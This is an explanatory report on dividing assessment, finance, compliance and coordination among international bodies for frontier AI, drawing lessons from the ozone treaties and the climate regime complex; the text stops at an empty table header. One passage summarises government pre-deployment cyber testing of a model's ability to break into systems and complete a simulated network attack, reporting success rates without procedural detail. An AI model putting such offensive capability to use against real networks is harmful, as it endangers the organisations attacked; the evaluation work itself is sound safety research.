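# Dividing assessment, finance, compliance and coordination among international bodies for frontier AI

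## The four functions and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today these are large models that write software, work through scientific problems and, when a developer connects them to tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Definitions vary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by an international group of experts, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and includes only the largest models to date.

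Frontier AI creates risks across borders because companies sell it across borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, and a criminal in a second country can use it against a hospital in a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it, and adds that governments hesitate to restrain their own firms while rivals press ahead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance with an agreement will probably require several countries to work together.

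In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and found most of them vague about the attributes such a body would need. Much of the vagueness comes from using one word, usually "governance" or "oversight", for different kinds of work.

### What each function produces

The functions are easiest to tell apart by their products. Assessment produces a finding, finance a transfer of money, compliance a judgment on somebody's conduct, and coordination a common decision or an agenda. A fifth task, rule-making, produces standards and obligations, and any design has to assign it to one or more bodies.

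Assessment means establishing and reporting what is known about capabilities, risks and remedies, without deciding what states must do. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose maxim, quoted by Maas and Villalobos, is to be relevant to policy and never to prescribe it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety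 and Governance* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the panel's role when it credits the IPCC with "policy-relevant recommendations".

Testing a model for conformity with a requirement is a different job from assessing it, even when the same laboratory does both with the same software. A conformity test has to end in a pass or a fail, while a good assessment often leaves questions open. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also argues that a certificate means little for a system that changes before the next measurement. Scholefield and colleagues, drawing on the researcher Luca Righetti, point out that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in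 that respect, but a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon.

Finance covers raising money and distributing it, both to run the bodies and to help states take part and comply. AI proposals tend to offer access to technology instead. Belfield's incentive for joining is access to advanced chips. Ho and colleagues suggest access to AI technology or computing resources, alongside financial and technical support for states that adopt the standards. Access may persuade a government to sign, but it does not cover running costs such as inspectors' salaries. A few plans do specify who would pay. Maas and Villalobos's review describes one by Rumman Chowdhury, in which companies that make or use generative AI would fund a global body through unconditional contributions. Finance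 overlaps with other functions when the money carries conditions. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which the review also mentions, shape domestic policy through conditional loans. Writing the conditions is rule-making, checking that they are met is compliance, and only the payment is finance.

Compliance contains three steps that people often run together. The first is verification, which establishes whether a party's declaration is true. Then somebody judges whether the facts amount to a breach, and somebody responds, with help or a penalty. Ho and colleagues order forms of verification from light to heavy: self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate; reviews of national regulation, as in aviation and shipping; and inspections of large data centres, modelled on nuclear safeguards. Each form leaves open who judges, and the body that judges need not be the one that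 responds. Robert Trager and colleagues, whose plan both reviews describe, would have an international organisation certify countries and leave it to states to restrict trade with the uncertified ones. Ho and colleagues point to the same division in aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

Coordination means convening states, setting the agenda and connecting the work of the other bodies. It is easily mistaken for rule-making because the same people often do both at the same meeting. One test is whether anyone could later breach what they agreed. The Bletchley countries' decision to commission a scientific report was coordination because it set no standard that a developer or state could violate. A conference of parties that adopts a protocol with binding limits is making rules.

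Rule-making also needs to be separated from assessment, as the argument over compute thresholds shows. Researchers can measure how closely training compute tracks capability, but that measurement can't settle where the legal threshold should be. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare set it at 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Choosing among those numbers means deciding how much risk to accept and how many developers to burden.

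### One test, several uses

These definitions are somewhat hard to apply to a real case. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which the institute later described as pre-deployment testing. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden token. Before April 2025 no model could complete any exercise at that level. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps.

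The institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to install security updates and control access, but it issued no ruling and has no power to issue one. techUK (2024) explained to its members that the institute is not a regulator and does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The developer imposed the restrictions. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic kept the model from general availability and assembled a consortium, Project Glasswing, to harden existing software.

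If the result goes into a report, the test serves assessment. Three successes in ten attempts is a good enough finding for this purpose, provided the caveats are included. The path from test to report can be short because the *International AI Safety Report* has its secretariat inside the same British institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Now suppose that a treaty obliged developers to lock away any model able to attack a corporate network unaided. The same result would then be used to judge compliance, but it would not be enough to settle the question. Rule-makers would have to decide beforehand whether succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts counts as able, and whether an undefended network counts. They would also have to specify a computing budget. The institute gave each attempt 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and expects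 that a larger budget would produce better results, so the answer might depend on how much computing the tester bought. A verifier would have to confirm that the test followed the specification, and a judge would still have to decide the doubtful cases. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in a proposal that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, so an inconclusive result would stop the model. Righetti wants tests strong enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, and under that approach an inconclusive result would not stop it.

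Testing can also be mandatory even when the tester has no power over the outcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require developers to have their models evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The framework therefore separates the evaluation from the decision to release, but the requirement would have little effect if CAISI had too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

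A fund might also use the result, for example to decide on a grant for a country that wants to protect its hospitals' networks. The test would then serve finance, but it shows only that weakly defended networks are exposed. The fund would need a separate assessment of need to find out which country has the most of these networks or the least money to fix them. If ministers only put the result on the agenda of their next meeting, they are using it for coordination.

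### Two published classifications

Ho and colleagues list eight functions and group them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would run joint technical research. Maas and Villalobos sort a wider literature into seven models and place Ho's four institutions among them. The table compares both classifications with the functions defined above, and its numbers refer to the seven models.

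| Function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Commission on Frontier AI; AI Safety Project in part | Scientific consensus-building (1); joint research (6) in part |
| Finance | No body of its own; Governance Organization and Collaborative in part | No model of its own; policy coordination (3) and distribution of benefits (7) in part |
| Compliance | Governance Organization | Enforcement (4); policy coordination (3) in part |
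| Coordination | No body of its own | Political consensus-building (2); policy coordination (3) and emergency response (5) in part |
| Rule-making | Governance Organization | Policy coordination (3); norm-setting (2) for non-binding norms |
| Outside these five | Collaborative (building models, giving access); Safety Project (research) | Joint research (6); access to technology (7) |

The assessment function matches well across the two papers. Finance hardly appears in either as a separate function, which is a gap given how much both discuss inducing states to take part. The word "coordination" can mislead because Maas and Villalobos's third model, "coordination of policy and regulation", includes bodies that regulate a technology directly, and most of that work is rule-making.

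The Governance Organization would combine several functions. It would write standards, help states meet them and perhaps check whether they had, so Maas and Villalobos place it under both their third and fourth models. Belfield's International AI Agency would combine even more, since it would promote research, share benefits, develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national institutes that would oversee audits of models and could also order a pause in development, so the same network would handle verification, judgment and response.

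Both classifications also suggest which functions combine easily. Ho and colleagues pair the Commission with the Safety Project, and the Collaborative with safety research. Maas and Villalobos sketch four hybrids, including one that joins regulation to monitoring and one that joins scientific to political consensus-building. None of these combinations puts scientific consensus-building and compliance monitoring in one body. Neither group of authors argues that these two functions must stay apart, and Ho and colleagues expressly decline to call their grouping the best. But Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between experts and the policymakers who act for their states, which is in tension with Maas and Villalobos's hybrid of scientific and political consensus-building.

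### Three designs

The four functions can be arranged in three ways. In the first, one agency performs all or most of the work under a single governing body, though it may divide the labour internally. For example, Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by the researcher Gutierrez for a single initiative with a forum of member states, technical bodies and an arbitration board to hear complaints.

The second design gives the functions to separate bodies under one treaty, as the ozone treaties do. States often set this up through a framework convention, in which they first agree on general duties and institutions, then add detailed protocols. The parties meet as a conference, which can, for instance, tell a fund to pay for a remedy that the scientific body has identified.

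In the third design, separate bodies operate with no common authority over them, which political scientists call a regime complex. Scholefield and colleagues count the UN, the G7, the Council of Europe, technical standards bodies and the AI safety institutes among the members of the present regime complex. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises the possibility that AI governance may develop this way instead of following the nuclear model. The second and third designs both give different functions to different bodies, which is called functional separation, but they differ in who can act when the assessors report a danger and the body that checks compliance ignores it. Under a common treaty the conference of parties can step in, whereas in a regime complex nobody has the authority, and a government that dislikes one body's answer can try another.

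Legal form alone does not show which design a proposal uses, because a treaty can create one agency or several bodies. The popular phrase "an IAEA for AI", for example, refers to an agency that works alongside a separate treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute dates from 1956, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the treaty as setting the commitments and the agency as verifying them. Belfield copies this arrangement by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement alongside his agency. Under the agreement, only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. His plan looks like the single-agency design, but it splits compliance between the agency, which would monitor, and the agreement, which would contain the penalty.

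## The ozone treaties: four functions in separate bodies under one treaty

Ozone-depleting chemicals thin the ozone layer over every country, wherever they escape, so no government could protect its population alone. The Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework convention, committed states to cooperate but did not require any cuts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added binding limits, at first mainly on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam.

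The Protocol now has 198 parties. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaties' permanent staff, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The Protocol is the clearest working example of a treaty that divides functions among separate bodies. Experts carry out assessments, a fund provides finance, a committee of ten governments reviews compliance, and a yearly meeting of all the parties makes decisions.

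### The panels

*Article 6* of the Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years. At least a year before each reassessment, they must convene expert panels, whose members and topics they choose. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, started the process in 1988 with four panels, according to the Secretariat's history, *Assessment Panels*. There are now three. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to health and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies substitutes and their costs.

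Panel members serve as experts and do not represent governments. Under the scientific panel's first terms of reference, which the Ozone Secretariat still publishes, members were to be internationally recognised atmospheric scientists, and a working group of the parties was to make recommendations. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes the same division in practice, with the experts setting out options and giving no advice on policy. More than 200 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 scientific assessment. TEAP is much smaller, with 18 members from 12 countries in 2016, according to Jack Schick, a former American climate negotiator writing for the Belfer Center. Some members came from industry, and the panel needed them because the peer-reviewed journals did not yet cover the newest technology. The drawback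 is a possible conflict of interest, since experts who know whether a new refrigerant works may be employed by the company that sells it.

The panels work by consensus among their members. Schick points out that the parties cannot change TEAP's reports, whereas governments can omit or qualify findings in the summaries of the climate panel, the IPCC. But the parties control the panels' workload and the questions they answer. In July 2026 they gave TEAP guidance for a supplementary report on its latest funding estimate, as IISD reported. In November they restructured one of its technical committees and required two others to report only every second year. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore press for further analysis or for fewer reports.

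### The Multilateral Fund

The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990 to help developing countries comply. The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of doing so. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its coolant, for example, the Fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory's ordinary running costs. Developed countries had contributed $5 billion by November 2023. The Stimson Center credits the prospect of this money with persuading countries such as China to join.

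A 14-member Executive Committee approves projects and oversees spending. Each year, the Meeting of the Parties elects seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries. If the committee votes, a decision needs two-thirds of all members and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can run the Fund alone. The chair alternates between the groups. UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank carry out the approved projects.

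All the parties, not the committee, negotiate how much money the Fund receives. TEAP estimates what developing countries will need over three years. For 2027–2029 it put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new contributions and the rest was carried over from earlier years. The total is 56% of TEAP's lower figure and well below the record $965 million for 2024–2026 that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports. TEAP's independent estimate makes the shortfall visible, but TEAP cannot make donors cover it.

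### The Implementation Committee

Each party reports its production, imports and exports of the listed substances every year. The Implementation Committee examines cases in which a party may have exceeded its limits. Under the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), the committee has ten member governments, which the parties elect for two years with regard to geographical balance. It normally meets twice a year. A member involved in a case takes no part in drafting or adopting the recommendations on it.

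A case can begin in any of these ways:

- Another party raises concerns in writing, with supporting information.
- The Secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its report, and the party does not answer or the two sides cannot settle the matter.
- A party admits that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

The Secretariat's power to raise a case matters because governments may hesitate to accuse one another. The committee then tries to establish the facts and causes "as best it can". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It looks for an amicable solution, keeps in touch with the Fund's Executive Committee about financial and technical help, and sends recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties. It cannot impose penalties itself. In 1992 the parties adopted a list of possible responses (reprinted in the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*):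 assistance, cautions and the suspension of rights under the Protocol.

Election disputes can also leave the committee, which reviews compliance, short of members. In November 2025 a dispute over the Eastern European nomination for one seat kept the parties from agreeing on the full membership, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Five of the ten seats stayed empty for more than six months, until the parties chose Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway at an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok on 14 July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

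### The Meeting of the Parties and the Secretariat

The Protocol divides the work among separate bodies but leaves final authority with the Meeting of the Parties, where every party has a seat. The Meeting convenes yearly and tries to decide by consensus. It sets the panels' terms, elects both committees, fixes the Fund's budget, changes the controls and makes the final decision on whether a party has complied. At Kigali in November 2026, it adopted 22 decisions in six days.

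The Secretariat, in Nairobi, connects the bodies. It collects the national data, passes the panels' reports to the parties, prepares the committee's cases and supports the meetings.

### One control, from advice to review

The phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) shows the bodies working in sequence. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs because HCFCs do less damage to ozone, though they still do some. In 2006 the parties asked TEAP to assess further measures, with a focus on HCFCs. Countries including Micronesia, Argentina, Brazil and the United States then campaigned for earlier deadlines, and in September 2007 the parties agreed to them by consensus. For developing countries, the new schedule moved the freeze on consumption from 2016 to 2013 and the phase-out date from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance afterwards for servicing existing equipment.

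The decision created costs, so TEAP included them in its calculations for the Fund. The estimate for 2027–2029 still includes the remaining HCFC work, along with cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of substitutes. Each government licenses trade in the chemicals and reports the totals. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each substance by the damage it does to ozone. This gives each country a single number that the Secretariat can compare with a limit.

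North Korea's figure for 2013, the first year of the freeze, exceeded the limit. The Implementation Committee reviewed the case, and in November 2014 the parties recorded the breach and noted North Korea's plan to return to compliance under annual ceilings. They did not have to argue about whether the limit applied or how to measure the result. The panels, the Fund and the committee had each done a separate part of the work, but all used the same list of substances and the same units.

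### How the parties tighten a control

The 2007 decision was an adjustment, so it took effect without ratification by any national parliament. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties may use the panels' assessments to change the amount and timing of cuts in substances that the treaty already lists. The Secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment.

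The original text also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users great weight. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this condition with a majority among developing countries and a majority among the other parties. The Fund's Executive Committee uses the same double majority rule.

After adoption the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the adjustment normally binds all of them six months later, including any that voted against it. The whole interval is somewhat longer:

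| Adopted | Binding on all parties | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| London, 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | just over 8 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | about 10 months |
| Vienna, 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 months |

The London dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the Vienna dates from the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). After the panels have done their work, a new limit takes at least a year, and usually more, to become binding, including the six months' notice of the proposal.

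Adding a new substance is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in October 2016, and ten years later 176 of the 198 had ratified it, according to allAfrica. A treaty on frontier AI could use the adjustment procedure for limits such as a compute threshold. States would ratify the duties once, and the parties could later change the threshold. The procedure would be less useful against a danger that the drafters had not listed.

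### Russia misses the deadline

Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia and four other Eastern European countries said they would miss the deadline and asked for more time. The rules already allowed a party to report its own failure to comply, and the Implementation Committee treated the statement as such a report.

In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties adopted a decision on Russia despite its objections. The decision supported international aid for the phase-out, but if questions arose about Russia's reports or conduct, Russia would have to settle them with the committee to be paid. It also restricted Russian exports of the chemicals, with exceptions for some former Soviet states. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, which serves developing countries, so most of the aid came through the Global Environment Facility,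 a separate fund that works with the World Bank.

Russian factories kept producing CFCs after the deadline. In 1998 donors agreed on a further scheme through the World Bank to pay the country's seven producers to close, and production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late. Also in 1998, the parties adopted *Decision X/10*, in which they asked the Implementation Committee to report any persistent pattern of non-compliance and recommend a response.

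The case supports separate bodies, with some reservations. The committee could question Russia's data without controlling the money, and its questions mattered because the donors' money depended on the answers. But the arrangement was slow and needed a fund from outside the treaty. It also had an easy start, because Russia had admitted the problem before the breach began, so the procedure did not have to uncover anything.

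### CFC-11 reappears

No country reported the next problem, which involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Its production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 its concentration in the air had fallen only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north.

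In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down where the emissions came from. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase there accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced emissions to illegal production and use in China, and the Stimson Center notes that China then took targeted action. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 level.

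The treaty's compliance system had missed the problem for about five years. The Implementation Committee works largely from national data, which do not include illegal factories. A scientific network that measures the air independently of government reports discovered the problem. In November 2018 the parties asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate further, so the assessment bodies did much of the verification.

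A single agency would not necessarily have done better, because inspectors who visited only declared factories would also have missed the undeclared ones. An agency with the right to inspect on suspicion could have followed up the atmospheric findings without waiting for an invitation, but states could also give that right to a separate compliance body.

The parties have not closed the gap. In 2026 they were again discussing a difference between reported and observed emissions, this time of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. They encouraged governments to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Rigby's group could locate the source of the CFC-11 because there were stations downwind of eastern China. A similar source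 elsewhere might be much harder to find.

### What helped, and what AI shares

It helped the ozone bodies that few companies made the chemicals. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers. Similarly, a small number of developers train the most capable AI models, using chips from even fewer suppliers. The resemblance weakens once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, because the ability to run and alter the model is then no longer limited to a few companies.

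A larger difference is that AI is harder to measure. A tonne of CFC-11 is the same in every country, and some of what a factory hides will show up in the air. AI capabilities have no common unit, and a test result like the one for Mythos Preview can depend on the tester's computing budget. Training compute is easier to count, but it only approximates what a model can do. Nothing like atmospheric monitoring would let a laboratory on another continent detect a secret training run. An AI treaty that relied on declarations would therefore have the same weakness that the CFC-11 case exposed, without the measurements that revealed it.

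Substitutes made the ozone controls affordable. Industry resisted at first, then looked for alternatives once it saw that controls were coming, and a refrigerator works just as well with another gas. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, because the same capability is often both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can break into a network can also help defenders find the network's weaknesses before attackers do. Developers can add safeguards or restrict access, but a state that gives up the capability also loses its benefits.

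The last condition is the Protocol's restriction on trade in controlled substances with states outside the treaty. A country that stayed out risked losing both supplies and customers, which the Stimson Center calls a significant incentive to join and comply. Access to advanced chips could provide a similar incentive, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use it this way. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but a published model can be downloaded across a border. Because the ozone parties had all four conditions at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the Protocol's success. Frontier AI clearly shares the concentration of producers and, for chips, the possibility of trade restrictions, but it lacks a reliable measure and a harmless substitute.

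## Regime complexes in climate and in AI

The ozone bodies all answer to one Meeting of the Parties, but no single authority oversees the organisations that deal with climate change. Political scientists therefore treat climate change as a standard example of a regime complex, and governments are now building another one for AI.

### Seeds and the origin of the idea

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, the seeds and other plant material that breeders use to develop new crops. Guey, Bougault and colleagues summarise Raustiala and Victor's definition in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) as a set of overlapping, non-hierarchical institutions that govern the same broad issue.

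Several agreements can apply to one sample of rice. The Convention on Biological Diversity gives the country where the plant grows sovereign rights over it. A 2001 treaty under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization makes it easier for breeders to exchange samples of rice and other listed crops. If a breeder then develops a new variety, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires member states to offer some form of legal protection for it. Industrial countries that wanted stronger property rights pressed for them in trade negotiations, while many developing countries preferred to argue in the biodiversity and agriculture bodies, where they had more support. Choosing the body most likely to give the answer one wants is called forum shopping. Raustiala and Victor also observed that governments often use vague wording to cover a conflict between two treaties,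 then work it out when they put the rules into practice.

The seed agreements divide the work by topic (conservation, farming and trade), and each body makes rules for its own topic. Governments can also divide a regime complex by membership, with rich and developing countries doing the same job in separate groups, or by function, with one body handling science and another handling money. A regime complex therefore does not guarantee functional separation. For example, ten AI bodies that all published ethical principles would form a regime complex even though they all did the same work.

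Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011. They placed regime complexes on a scale between a single integrated institution and a scatter of unconnected ones. In their view, a loose set of climate bodies could do better than any comprehensive treaty that governments were likely to accept, because each part could adapt separately and willing states could go ahead without the rest. But this holds only if the complex works well, and they proposed six criteria for judging that:

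- **Coherence:** the bodies' rules are compatible and preferably reinforce one another.
- **Accountability:** the bodies answer to governments and also to the wider public.
- **Determinacy:** the rules are clear enough for a state to know what others expect of it.
- **Sustainability:** the arrangement can survive political shocks.
- **Epistemic quality:** the rules fit the available scientific knowledge.
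- **Fairness:** the benefits reach many states, including weak ones.

The ozone treaties do well on determinacy, since North Korea's breach came down to one number and one limit. Climate is a harder case.

### Who does what on climate

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) lists the main parts of the climate complex. The list mixes all three kinds of division. The IPCC and the Green Climate Fund are defined by function, the International Energy Agency by topic, and the G20 by its selected group of states. The list also includes the C40 network of cities and an alliance of private financial firms.

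The IPCC carries out assessment. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, four years before governments adopted the UN climate convention, so the convention's parties have no authority over it. When they wanted a report in 2015 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, they had to invite the IPCC to write one. The parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, can assign work to their assessment panels. The IPCC's looser link protects its scientists from the negotiators, but it also means nobody can make the timing of its assessments fit the schedule of the negotiations.

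Climate finance comes from many institutions. The Green Climate Fund and the Global Environment Facility operate under guidance from the convention's parties. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the regional development banks run their own climate programmes and answer to their own boards. A government that wants to build a sea wall may be able to apply to several of these institutions, each with its own conditions.

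The climate complex has much weaker arrangements for compliance. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own emission targets and report on their progress, and technical experts review the reports. A committee of 12 experts can take up a case when, for example, a country fails to submit a target or a required report. The committee may not examine the content of the target and cannot impose penalties. The agreement does not legally oblige a country to achieve its target. The climate complex has a respected scientific body and several funds, but no body that can rule that a country has cut its emissions too little.

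The yearly conference of the parties does most of the coordination, alongside the G20 and other groups. But national targets generally leave out emissions from international flights and shipping, which governments handle through the UN's aviation and maritime agencies.

Overlaps can do damage when two bodies' rules conflict. Klein and Patrick count the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as part of the climate complex, and many of the chemicals it controls are also greenhouse gases. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 produce HFC-23 as a by-product. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a factory in a developing country could earn tradable credits by destroying its HFC-23. Michael Wara, an American lawyer, calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that such factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. The complex did badly on coherence,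 because the Kyoto credits in effect rewarded production of a chemical that the Montreal Protocol was phasing out. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol had no power to cancel them.

Having a choice of forums can also help. Governments that wanted binding cuts in HFCs made little progress in the climate talks, so they took the matter to the parties to the ozone treaty, who already had a fund, a reporting system and a habit of reaching agreement. Some governments objected that HFCs do not harm the ozone layer and belonged in the climate negotiations. The supporters were also forum shopping, but the forum they chose was able to act, and the result was the Kigali Amendment.

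### Why AI was likely to go the same way

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Within a year, according to Klein and Patrick's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex instead, for three reasons.

Klein and Patrick argue that governments need to understand the science of AI, spread access to the technology and regulate its military uses all at once, and that a division of labour suits this better than a single institution. Separate bodies also let governments choose members to fit the task. Some questions can go to the whole UN, and others to a small group with the relevant skills or shared aims, or to a body in which companies have seats. A regime complex can also start without a treaty. Klein and Patrick expected binding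 agreements to be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so governments would have to begin with non-binding declarations.

The argument about several fronts supports functional separation more than a regime complex, because the ozone parties divided their work under one treaty. Membership and speed are better reasons for doing without a common authority. Both weaken compliance, however, because a state cannot breach a declaration that does not bind it, and a small group has little power over states outside it.

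Klein and Patrick divide the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing the benefits, and collective security. The first is assessment and the second is mostly rule-making. They do not treat compliance or coordination as separate functions, but they do warn that without an authoritative institution, or even a "high-level conductor", bodies may duplicate one another or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. They also concede that a regime complex can intensify rivalry, because states that dislike one institution can turn to another or found a competitor. They consider this especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They describe cyberspace as a cautionary tale in which discord among major powers fragmented governance.

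The proposed remedies are modest. Countries would negotiate shared principles from the outset and include rivals where they can, as Britain did when it invited China to the Bletchley summit. These steps could make the international bodies more compatible, but they would not give anyone the authority to settle a dispute between two of them.

### More than a hundred institutions

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested the description against data in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), for which they coded more than a hundred international AI institutions. Guey and colleagues call it the first systematic analysis of the field. Geith's conference paper *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* explains the underlying approach. It describes a regime complex by roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how closely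 they connect (density) and whether any of them outranks the rest (hierarchy), and it uses a new dataset to follow AI institutions from 2015 to 2024.

The 2025 study found that the AI institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe, and differ only weakly by function. The last finding matters most for the question of separate bodies. AI already has many separate bodies, but they do not divide the work as those under the ozone treaties do, and many of them do similar things for different groups of members. A government that wanted to divide functions among the existing institutions would have to persuade several of them to give up work they already do.

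This kind of count gives a small forum and a large treaty organisation equal weight, so it reveals little about which institutions have influence. The data also stop in 2024, before the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel and before China proposed an organisation of its own.

### Fifteen instruments and one proposal

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Guey and colleagues tried to locate it among the existing bodies in a draft of June 2026, a month before any state had signed its founding agreement. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They selected 15 prominent instruments and institutions, including WAICO itself, and coded each from a public document. They recorded who may join, how much machinery the body has and which principles it emphasises. For the principles they gave scores of 0,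 0.5 or 1 and combined them in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a document leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The table gives some of the results. Breadth runs from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (a body open to all states), and development runs from 0 to 2. The last column counts how many of five parts a body already has: a published charter, permanent staff, its own budget, rules for making decisions and a settled list of members.

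| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
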